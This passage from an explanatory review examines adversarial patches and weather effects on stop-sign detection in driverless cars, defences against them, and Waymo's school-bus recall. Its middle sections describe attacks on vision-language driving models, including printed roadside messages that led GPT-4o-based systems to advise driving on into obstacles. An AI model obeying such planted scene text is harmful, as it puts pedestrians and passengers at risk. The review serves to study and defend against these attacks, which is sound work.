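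Speed made a large difference. The corrected 2022 attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 m, but in only 4% between 10 and 15 m. At 35 mph the vehicle has to start braking at about 20 m, before the attack stops working. At 25 mph it doesn't have to brake until about 10 m, and by then YOLO v5 has been detecting the sign in most frames for several metres.

The original result of zero violations also depended on hard braking, at 6 m/s². When the group limited braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the uncorrected 2022 attack made the vehicle run the sign in 20% of drives with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Over six combinations of tracker settings and braking rates, the violation rate averaged 18% for the uncorrected attack and 98% for the corrected one. The group does not report how often the vehicle ran the sign without an attack at the gentler rate,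 so the attack may not account for all of these violations. Still, a vehicle cannot brake hard on snow, so a result that depends on hard braking is weak evidence of safety in winter.

A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector was dangerous even without the corrections. In the group's simulations, the vehicle hit the pedestrian in about 47% of drives with the original pattern and 82% with a corrected one. The simulated vehicle relied on its camera, but many driverless vehicles would also detect a person with lidar.

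These results also have limits in the other direction. The attacks were white-box, all measurements were made in sunny weather, and each violation rate is based on ten runs. The vehicle also had no stored map. Spatial memory, which Wang and colleagues later found in production cars, would probably help less than a map, because a car can only remember a sign it has already detected, and the corrected attacks were strongest at long range, where the car would normally first detect the sign.

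### Vehicles without a separate sign detector

All of this assumes that the vehicle's software works in stages, with a detector that passes its findings to a tracker. Some newer systems are end-to-end models, in which one trained network turns camera images into a planned path or driving commands. Others use a vision-language model, which describes the scene in words and recommends an action. Either kind may have no tracker keeping a list of detected signs. It may still learn to combine frames, but engineers cannot look up how many misses it tolerates the way they can with H and R.

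Many of these models do not obey stop signs in the first place. For their study of false stop signs, *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) needed a simulated driver that stops for a stop sign and drives on when there is none. They tried 27 high-performing driving agents from a competition based on CARLA, a widely used simulator, and only one behaved that way. They suspect the scoring is to blame, because the competition penalises running a stop sign less than many other offences. Hiding stop signs would probably do little to worsen the driving of the other 26.

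The exception was SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret the camera image. The researchers replaced the stop sign at a junction with pedestrians whose shirts had a picture of a red flower. In some runs, the flower concealed a pattern meant to make a network report a stop sign. A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never made the vehicle stop for a false sign. The table gives the results for two pedestrians who each wore half of the picture, with the halves lined up from the vehicle's viewpoint.

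| Shirts | Standing: average stop sign reports per run | Standing: full stops | Walking: average stop sign reports per run | Walking: full stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower with hidden pattern | 25.8 | 0 of 10 | 22.3 | 5 of 10 |
| Plain flower | 26.3 | 0 of 10 | 23.0 | 3 of 10 |
| Ordinary shirts | 21.8 | 0 of 10 | 13.0 | 1 of 10 |

SimLingo made more false stop-sign detections when the pedestrians stood still, but it came to a full stop only when they walked. The researchers think that pedestrians who kept pace with the car kept the picture in view and made the vehicle slow down earlier, so later detections could stop it. As with the tracker, even many false detections led to a wrong action only if they came at the right time. Timing would also explain why an older false-sign attack, recognised only at short range, never stopped the vehicle in simulations by Ma and colleagues, even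 though they used the detector that attack had targeted.

The hidden pattern may have contributed little. On the detector the researchers used to design it, the pattern raised the success rate from 0.7% to 32.6%, but SimLingo identified the plain flower as a stop sign just as often. With ten runs each, the difference between five stops and three could easily be chance. Even a gap of five stops to one would arise by chance about one time in seven. The flower's red colour and rounded shape probably account for most of the effect, as they seem to for the false signs designed by Ma and colleagues.

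SimLingo also reported a stop sign about six times per run when there were no pedestrians and no sign. It had evidently learned to associate stop signs with junctions. These reports did not make it stop. A model that uses such context might slow down at a junction where an attacker has hidden the sign, which a conventional sign detector would not do, but the study did not test hidden signs.

### Patches on billboards and other vehicles

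Other studies from 2026 tested whether a printed pattern elsewhere in the scene could change what a driving model does. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) placed patches on a bus shelter and a billboard in CARLA and tested three vision-language driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. The patches were meant to make the models advise driving on at a crossing while a pedestrian crossed, or turning towards a concrete barrier on a highway.

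With a patch, the models gave the unsafe advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. At the crossing, the patch reduced the share of Dolphins' descriptions that mentioned the pedestrian from 92% to 21%. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of its descriptions with the patch, but gave the unsafe advice in 68% of frames, so in some frames it must have mentioned the pedestrian and advised driving on anyway.

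The unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive sampled frames, and Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a vote over three to five frames would not help. The 8 to 12 samples they report do not quite fit their timings. They sampled the video every half second, and at the stated speeds the patch would be in view for about 3.5 seconds before the vehicle passed it, which allows about seven samples unless the vehicle slowed down. Even so, a vote over a few frames would fail if the errors lasted for most of the approach.

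In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, the same group tested patches made for one of the models on the other two. The patches kept 73% to 91% of their effect and still worked in 65% to 79% of frames. Stop sign patches have usually transferred much less well between conventional detectors. Dolphins and LeapVAD were especially vulnerable to each other's patches, which the group attributes to similarities in their image-processing networks. Knowing which image network a manufacturer uses would therefore help an attacker, even one without access to the rest of the model.

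Both studies counted unsafe advice, not crashes, and neither included a stop sign. A manufacturer could have a separate system override the advice, for example by braking whenever lidar detects a person in the road.

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, came closer to measuring collisions. They attacked four end-to-end planners that score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one. If a planner scores a safe path at 2.1 and an unsafe one at 1.9, an attack that shifts the difference by slightly more than 0.2 makes it choose the unsafe one. None of the four planners then checked the chosen path for safety. The researchers digitally added a patch to images of other vehicles and calculated how often the chosen path led to a collision that was the planner's fault.

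| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The patch seriously affected DiffusionDrive but barely changed GTRS-DP, which performed nearly as badly without it. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the planner. Digital attacks that changed the whole front-camera image had much larger effects, with collision rates of 26% to 51%.

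The patch studies show that removing the separate detector does not remove the weakness. They do not establish whether vehicles without a separate detector would run an altered stop sign more or less often than conventional ones. None of the studies ran the test needed to establish this, which Wang and colleagues did by using a real sign that the attack hides and counting complete drives past the stop line.

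### Printed text as an instruction

Vision-language models can also read a handwritten notice and may follow its instructions. Conventional sign classifiers don't have this weakness because they can only assign a sign to one of the types they were trained on.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for printed messages that would make such models choose a wrong action. One of their targets was DriveLM, a driving system that asks a language model a series of questions about images from six cameras. The attacker could send images to the model and see its answers, but not its internal workings. On street scenes not used in the search, a printed sign produced the attacker's chosen action 82% of the time when DriveLM ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 2% without the sign. With InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate was 51% with the sign and 33% without it.

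The group also put printed signs in view of a small robot car's camera while another robot blocked its way, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o's decision was to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the other robot, 93% with the sign off to one side, and 4% without a sign. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 54%, 42% and 17%. These figures count decisions on separate photographs, so they do not show whether the car would have kept moving long enough to hit the obstacle.

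In one example, GPT-4o described the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as evidence that going ahead was safe. A tracker would not have corrected this error, because the model read the sign accurately but wrongly relied on it.

Not every message worked. DriveLM correctly waited for pedestrians despite one plain sign with an instruction to proceed, but it proceeded when the sign had the same word in different colours. Wording generally mattered more than appearance, however. Messages in Spanish and Chinese also worked, which could make an attack less obvious to people who do not read those languages.

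GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, but better models are not necessarily harder to mislead with text. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL because GPT-4o reads text better. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable devices, placed misleading text in scenes shown to 12 models and found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily protect them.

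A vehicle cannot ignore all instructions in the scene, because some, such as stop signs, must be obeyed. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the difficulty of telling which instructions to follow "trust boundary confusion". The same "turn right" notice may direct traffic around a roadblock, apply only to a car park, or be intended to mislead. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly on image editing and household robot tasks. None reliably followed the helpful instructions while rejecting the misleading ones. Some models largely ignored text in the scene even though they could read it. Those with better spatial perception paid more attention to the text, but followed misleading instructions more readily than genuine safety warnings.

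## Can sign reading be made robust?

Researchers have proposed many ways to make sign reading more robust. Each deals with certain kinds of damage and has drawbacks, such as more computing time, more false alarms or lower accuracy on ordinary signs. A defence against altered signs also has to work against attackers who know about it, because anyone can buy a car and study it. Defending against bad weather is easier because the weather does not change in response to the defence.

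### Restoring the image before reading it

One approach to bad weather is to clean up the picture first. Ahmed, Kamal and Hasan (2020), in *DFR-TSD*, built a system that does this with four kinds of network in sequence:

1. A condition classifier looks at a shrunken copy of the frame and decides whether it shows rain, snow, haze, a dirty lens, lens blur or none of these.
2. If it finds a condition, an enhancement network trained for that condition alone redraws the frame as it would look in clear air. A clean frame skips this step.
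3. A detector, which learned from clean video only, finds the signs.
4. A classifier names them.

The enhancement network learned from CURE-TSD, the collection of videos with simulated weather, where every degraded frame has a clean twin. Training made the following sum as small as possible:

$$L = L_{\text{sign}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{content}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term is the average difference in pixel values between the restored sign and the clean one. The content term compares edges and fine detail, and the detector term adds a penalty when the detector misses the sign in the restored picture. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ vary by condition. The table gives results averaged over the five conditions and five strengths.

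| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No restoration, detector trained on clean video | 83.6% | 34.8% |
| No restoration, detector retrained on bad weather too | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Restoration trained on the whole image | 93.2% | 60.7% |
| Restoration trained on the sign only | 93.0% | 64.7% |
| Sign only, plus the detector term | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| Full system | 91.1% | 70.7% |

A sign fills a tiny part of the frame, so a network scored on the whole image can score well by cleaning up the sky and the road. Scoring it on the sign alone raised recall by four points.

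Restoration cannot bring back detail that never reached the camera. In the heaviest snow, the full system found 44.7% of signs, compared with 80.2% on clean video. In haze, it found only 59.0% even at the faintest level, which people can hardly see. Ahmed and colleagues blame a shortage of training data for haze. Another possible reason is that CURE-TSD has haze only in its filmed clips, which may be harder than the rendered ones in any weather.

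The small gain from retraining is surprising, since training on night images made a very large difference in the Indian tests. The retrained detector may have been a weak baseline. The condition classifier was right 99.98% of the time, but its task was easy because the same software had produced the weather in the training and test videos. A wet winter evening with a dirty lens fits none of its six categories. Nobody tested the system against altered signs, and its extra networks would give an attacker more targets.

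### A confidence threshold for each kind of weather

A less demanding option is to change only the confidence threshold, not the image or the network. Bad weather lowers a detector's scores, so a threshold that suits a clear day discards too many real objects in fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, from November 2026, tests a separate threshold for each condition, set by conformal risk control.

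The developer first decides what average share of objects the detector may miss, α, and collects n labelled images of one condition, such as fog. For each possible threshold τ, the software works out the share of objects missed in each image and averages these shares to get R(τ). It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1/(n+1) is a safety margin for the worst case, in which the detector misses every object in the next image. With α at 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects in a set of 100 fog images, or 12% in a set of only ten. Meeting this limit keeps the expected share of missed objects in a new image at or below 20%, as long as the new image is effectively a random draw from the same conditions.

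The bound held on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. Separate thresholds kept the share of missed objects at about 19% in each condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all four missed 25% in fog. On a larger set of American driving images, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and getting back to 20% meant accepting far more false alarms, between 43 and 117 per image.

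Those tests used vehicles and people, not signs. A tracker would discard false alarms that flicker from frame to frame, but a car that brakes for stop signs could not tolerate many that persist. The method also needs the weather as an input, and the camera-based estimators in the study could not reliably identify fog. Between 11% and 18% of objects went undetected at every threshold, so changing the threshold cannot bring the miss rate below that. The bound also does not cover attacks, because a sign altered to avoid detection is not a random sample.

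The same work proposes letting the developer set the price directly, as the number of false alarms λ worth accepting to avoid one miss. Suppose a detection has probability p of being real. Keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp, so the software should keep it when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If one miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the best threshold for accepting a detection is a 9.1% probability that the sign is real. This threshold works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate, and in fog they were too low, since 17% of the detections near it were real signs. With the relative weight of misses and false alarms held fixed, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the weighted total of errors by no more than 3% compared with a single threshold. Separate thresholds therefore let a developer hold the miss rate steady as the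 weather changes, but each extra detection still brings about as many additional false alarms as before.

### Training on altered signs

Adversarial training is the most common defence against altered signs. For each training image, the developer runs an attack on the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that solve

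$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change, S the set of changes the attacker may make, and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attack. An attack of ten steps makes training several times slower, but the finished network runs as fast as one trained without attacks.

Protection is mostly limited to changes like those seen in training. In *AdROD*, S. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary YOLO detector with one trained on stop signs that carried adversarial patches. They also tested their own defence, AdROD, which uses no attacked images in training. The table gives the share of images in which each attack made the detector miss, mislabel or badly misplace the object. All the patches were digital.

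| Attack | Ordinary detector | Trained on stop sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, Robust Physical Perturbations | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Stop sign, corrected attack by Wang and colleagues | 72.8% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Traffic light, wide patch | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
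| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |

Training on stop signs worked well for stop signs, helped somewhat with cars and traffic lights, and did not help with people. Its advantage on stop signs shrank when a faint pattern over the whole sign replaced the solid patch. The training also slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary images, from an mAP@50 of 0.562 to 0.539.

Even the 15% and 19% figures are probably too favourable to the trained detector. Wu and colleagues designed the patches using the ordinary detector and then tested them on the trained one, which makes this a transfer attack. An attacker with a copy of the trained detector could repeat the search using that copy.

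### A detector that changes with every frame

AdROD tries to deny the attacker a fixed target by randomly varying the detector. For each frame, the software draws random numbers, and a small network turns them into slight changes to the detector's weights. The software uses the same numbers to shuffle the pixels within each 4-by-4 block. Repeating this ten times gives ten detectors, each suited to its own shuffled picture. A patch that fools some of them rarely fools all of them in the same way, so the software keeps a low-confidence detection if the ten disagree strongly about it.

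Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one. On a small vehicle computer, speed fell from 67 frames a second to 5. A lighter version normally runs only the plain detector and starts the others when a tracked object abruptly vanishes for three frames. It ran at about 14 frames a second under attack and lost almost no speed otherwise. Some other defenses are much slower. ObjectSeeker, which covers parts of the image in turn, took 97 times as long as the plain detector, and the corrected stop sign attack still worked in 65% of images.

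In a road test with a printed stop sign, the patch defeated the ordinary detector in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all frames between 8 and 4 m. Over the whole 20 m approach, it defeated the full version of AdROD in 2.5% of frames and the lighter one in 5.8%. AdROD did less well in a vehicle security competition, where attacks worked on its two versions in 22% to 35% of frames and on the ordinary detector in 72% to 76%. In simulated drives up to an altered stop sign, neither version missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h, and the lighter one rarely missed one at 40 km/h (25 mph).

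The printed patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m. The lighter version depends on a gap like that, because it can detect that a sign has vanished only if it was already tracking the sign. ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack, hid a stop sign for nearly the whole approach. Against that attack, the lighter version would have almost nothing to track and would probably never start the other detectors.

Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows everything except the random numbers. This attacker samples some detectors from the same generator and designs a patch to fool them all. With two sampled detectors, the success rate was at most 25.7%, up from 19.5% for an attacker who knew nothing about the defence. With ten, it was only 15% to 18%. A well-informed attacker can always use the uninformed attacker's patch, so the search must have missed the best patches. A more capable attacker may do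 better than 25.7%.

### Covering the patch

A certified defence avoids this uncertainty by proving that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, however the attacker designs it. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this for classifiers by covering parts of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still ranked it as the best certified defence for single-label images.

For a crop 32 pixels square and a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the area, the defence uses 36 square masks in a 6 by 6 grid, each 9 pixels wide and starting 5 pixels after the last. The masks overlap enough that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is. The classifier labels the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels match, the software returns that label. If some differ from the majority, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and pairs it with every other mask in turn. It returns a minority label only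 if that label stays the same under every pair, and otherwise returns the majority label.

The proof requires checking the clean image beforehand under each of the 36 masks and each of the 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of masks, which makes 666 checks. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label in all of them, and an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that covers the patch leaves the same picture as it would on the clean image, so the label under that mask is correct and stays correct when a second mask is added. The correct label therefore always appears in the first round and passes the second. A wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

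Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass all 666 checks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser reaches 62.1% for patches covering 2% of the image, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Signs were much harder to certify. Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to the German benchmark in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) and certified only 1.7% of images with a small network and 4.8% with a larger one, ResNet-50.

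The masks over the centre of the crop hid the digits, and without the digits, limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Each of these four masks caused errors in 50% to 59% of images, compared with about 3% for a mask at the edge. The small network certified none of the 651 speed limit images.

Their remedy, published in November 2026, is to train the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing masks near the centre more often. The masks and checks do not change, so the proof still holds. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved PatchCleanser on general photographs by training on partly covered images.

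| Network | Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defence on | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small | With masks | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

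With ordinary training, the defence made results worse even on patched signs, but with mask training it helped both networks. Saxena and colleagues designed their patches to fool the undefended network, so an attacker who knows the defence might reduce ResNet-50's accuracy below 85.7%. No patch of the stated size can reduce it below 60.0% on these images, which is a stronger guarantee than any other defence here provides.

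The defence makes the classifier worse at reading ordinary signs. ResNet-50 with ordinary training and no defence misreads 0.8% of clean images, while the defended version misreads 6.3%, nearly eight times as many. A tracker would correct some of these errors, but every car would have a less accurate classifier on every drive to guard against a rare attack. The software also has to run the classifier at least 36 times for each crop.

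The guarantee is also narrow. On a stop sign 75 cm wide that fills the crop, it covers one square patch about 12 cm across. McAfee's strip of tape would fit inside that patch, but a poster, a large shadow or the 2017 stickers, which were spread over the sign, would not. Training cannot recover a digit that the masks hide completely, so some speed limit signs may never be certifiable. The defence also protects only the classifier, so it does not help when an alteration prevents the detector from finding the sign.

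### Comparing two networks

Many driving systems already run both a detector and a second network that outlines each object pixel by pixel, a task called instance segmentation. An attack designed for one network should affect the other differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use disagreement between the two networks' outputs to detect attacks.

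They count an object as consistent if both networks give it the same label and their boxes overlap sufficiently. If the detector reports N_det objects, the segmentation network N_seg, and M of them match, the consistency score is

$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}}, \qquad C_{\text{det}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}},\quad C_{\text{seg}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}}$$

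If the detector finds 10 objects, the segmentation network finds 8, and 6 match, C is 0.67. The software raises an alarm when C falls below a threshold.

The three Qualcomm researchers tested 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 street images and on versions of those images with faint digital changes across the whole picture. For the best pairs, which had similar designs, the area under the curve (AUC) was 99.9%, meaning that an attacked image scored lower than a clean one 99.9% of the time. The attack carried over from one network to the other but produced different false objects in each. The check ran at 20 frames a second.

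An attacker who knows about the check can try to fool both networks and make their mistakes agree. This weakened the check but didn't defeat it, raising the average consistency score under attack from about 0.1 to 0.52, compared with 0.91 for clean images, and lowering the AUC to 95%. Even with a high AUC, false alarms are a concern because a vehicle examines so many frames. If 1% of clean frames set off the alarm, a camera running at 20 frames a second would trigger a false alarm every five seconds on average.

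These figures are weak evidence about stop signs, because the digital attacks disrupted the whole scene. Suppose a street has ten objects and a sticker hides only the stop sign from the detector. The segmentation network finds all ten and the detector finds nine, so C is 0.95, which is higher than the clean average, and a single score for the image would miss the attack. Comparing the networks object by object, with special attention to signs, would be a better test.

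The group also ran a road test, driving towards a printed stop sign made with the ShapeShifter method from 50 m away. At 25 and 20 m the detector missed the sign, the segmentation network found it, and the check recorded an attack. The result is encouraging, but a quiet road with few other objects is the easiest case for this score, and the printed pattern targeted only the detector. The system also only logged the alarm, so the researchers would still have to decide how the car should respond. For a stop sign, the safest response is probably to rely on whichever network detects one.

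### Teaching a classifier what signs look like in words

Vision-language models are too slow for many cars, but they can help to train a smaller network. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) used one to describe each type of sign, for example as a red octagon that means stop. A text encoder turned the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers. The smaller network was trained to name each sign and to produce features close to the numbers for its description. It also learned from the sign names which signs are similar in meaning. The researchers removed the language parts after training, so they don't slow the network down in use.

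Four classifiers were tested on German and American signs with digital shadows, patches of light and printed-style stickers. Accuracy rose for every combination. On German signs, the largest gain under shadows was from 61% to 74%, while gains against stickers were only 2 to 5 points. Accuracy on clean signs improved in seven of eight cases.

The physical test used a real 35 mph sign with two bars stuck on it, covering about 19% of its surface. The ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and those trained with descriptions in 12 of 16. The 16 cases came from four photographs, each read by four classifiers, so a slightly different angle or light in one photograph could have changed several results. The camera was at most 4.58 m from the sign, a distance a car at 35 mph covers in 0.3 seconds. The test therefore cannot show whether the method helps at the distances where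 a driver or a vehicle has to react, or with other signs or stickers.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks either. They designed every attack on separate, fixed networks and left attacks on their own classifiers to future work. The method adds no overhead while driving and seems to do no harm, which is a good reason to use it, but nobody knows how much of the gain would remain under an attack designed against it.

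### Does robustness to weather protect against altered signs?

One kind of training that dealt with both problems would save developers a great deal of work. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran the best direct test on signs. In *From Snow to Rain*, they trained a small classifier in several ways and tested it on cropped signs with simulated snow and rain. One version used ordinary adversarial training, with faint changes to the pixels. Others used a generator that adds weather to clean signs, either at random or by searching for the weather that causes the most classification errors. That search solves the same equation as adversarial training, except that S contains kinds of snow or rain instead of changes to single pixels.

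| Training | Accuracy in heaviest snow | Accuracy in heaviest rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs only | Under 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training on pixels | Under 70% | 54.0% |
| Random generated weather | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst generated weather | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Adversarial training on pixels did not protect the classifier from weather and made it slightly worse in heavy rain. Training on weather helped. In heavy rain, the classifier reached 70.2% accuracy when its training searched for the worst mild rain, which was better than when it searched for the worst heavy rain.

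Earlier work on general photographs suggests why one kind of robustness does not always bring the other. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that adversarial training made networks less sensitive to fine patterns and more sensitive to the coarsest ones. Adversarial training therefore helped with noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect fine detail, but made performance worse in fog and low contrast, which change the coarse patterns. Under the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training.

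Evidence on whether training for bad weather also protects against attacks is less direct. One rival method that MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested was training with random blur and noise, which resemble some of the effects of bad weather. On German signs, it lowered accuracy under shadow attacks by 13 to 23 points and under sticker attacks by 1 to 6. Results on American signs were mixed. Nobody seems to have trained a sign reader on rain and snow and then tested it on altered signs, which would settle the question. A large benefit would be surprising, because random weather rarely resembles a pattern that an attacker has searched for.

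On present evidence, making sign reading robust to weather does not make it robust to altered signs, or vice versa. Developers have to train and test for each problem separately and for both together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combined adversarial patches with natural noise on ten general image classifiers. It found that attention-based networks, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, coped better than convolutional ones, but concluded that even those were not ready for the real world. A stored map helps with both problems, but only because it does not depend on the image.

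Worn signs may be an exception. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes an attack that imitates natural damage to a sign and still works when the altered sign is printed and photographed. Adversarial training and two methods of cleaning up the image each restored part of the lost accuracy. Because the imitation damage looks like real wear, training on the worst of it might also help a vehicle read signs that have aged naturally.

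## What road incidents show and what regulators demand

In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past them while the buses' stop arms were still out. This is the best-documented case of driverless cars disobeying a stop sign. A better detector would not have prevented it, because the cars had already reacted to the buses and the fault lay in their decision-making software.

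A vehicle may fail to detect a sign in time, misinterpret what it means or whether it applies, or interpret it correctly and still choose the wrong action. The table sorts the main American cases by these three types of failure. Most come from the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and several are still only allegations.

| Case | Where the failure lay | Basis |
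|---|---|---|
| Waymo car passes a bus in Atlanta, September 2025 | Seeing | Waymo's account |
| Waymo software fault, autumn 2025 | Deciding | Waymo's recall report |
| Waymo car passes a bus in Austin, January 2026 | Understanding, by a remote worker | Preliminary federal report |
| Other Waymo passes after the software fix | Unknown | Open federal query |
| Tesla crashes in glare and airborne dust | Seeing | Regulator's initial review, no final finding |
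| Teslas reported to have run red lights | Unknown | Reports under investigation |
| Tesla robotaxis said to speed in school zones | Unknown | Petition with three video links |

### A stop sign that is on no map

A school bus in the United States carries a small stop sign on a hinged arm that swings out from its side while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the arm folds back. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a December letter to Waymo, NHTSA counted signs mounted on buses as traffic control devices, along with signs on posts.

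A stored map can't include this sign, because the sign moves with the bus and applies only while the arm is out. A map could mark bus routes and regular stops, where a vehicle should be careful, but it couldn't show whether a bus is there now with its arm extended.

The software also has to keep checking a school bus's stop arm and lights for as long as the bus stands there, because remembering the sign is not enough. At an ordinary stop sign, a vehicle stops, gives way and drives on while the sign is still there, but doing the same at a school bus breaks the law.

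The arm is also small. US rules require it to be at least 45 cm across, compared with 75 cm for the roadside sign in the earlier examples. At 50 m, a 45 cm arm would be 18 pixels wide in the example camera's image. It would reach 30 pixels only at 30 m, but a vehicle travelling at 35 mph needs 34 m for a hard stop. A large yellow bus with flashing red lights is visible from much farther away, so a vehicle can start to slow down before it can make out the arm.

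### From the first passes to the recall

The first case to attract attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat came out of a side street on the right of a school bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm.

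According to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus partly blocked the driveway and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign. That would make the incident a perception failure. The explanation is plausible for the stop sign's arm, which is on the left of the bus and would be hidden from a car on the right. It is less convincing for the whole manoeuvre, because a stopped school bus with children getting off is a strong clue even when the arm is out of view.

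NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were by then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo's engineers found a different fault that same month. The company's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces it to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

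This was a decision-making failure. Two sensible rules conflicted, one to stay stopped for a bus and one to keep out of its way, and the software prioritised the wrong one. No improvement to the camera, detector or tracker would have corrected it. The rule about priority vehicles had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour, which shows that a change to one part of the software can cause a failure in another.

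Waymo installed the corrected software on all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The recall did not require any cars to return to a garage, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already finished the repair.

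By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had already questioned whether the repair worked. It had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of them happened in November, after Waymo told the district it had updated its software, and TechCrunch places those five after 17 November. TechCrunch's date is hard to accept because the district reported all five in a letter dated 20 November, only about three days later. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the new software.

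The district also recorded a pass on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools when children arrive and leave. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

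### The passes after the fix

The best account of a later school bus pass comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road.

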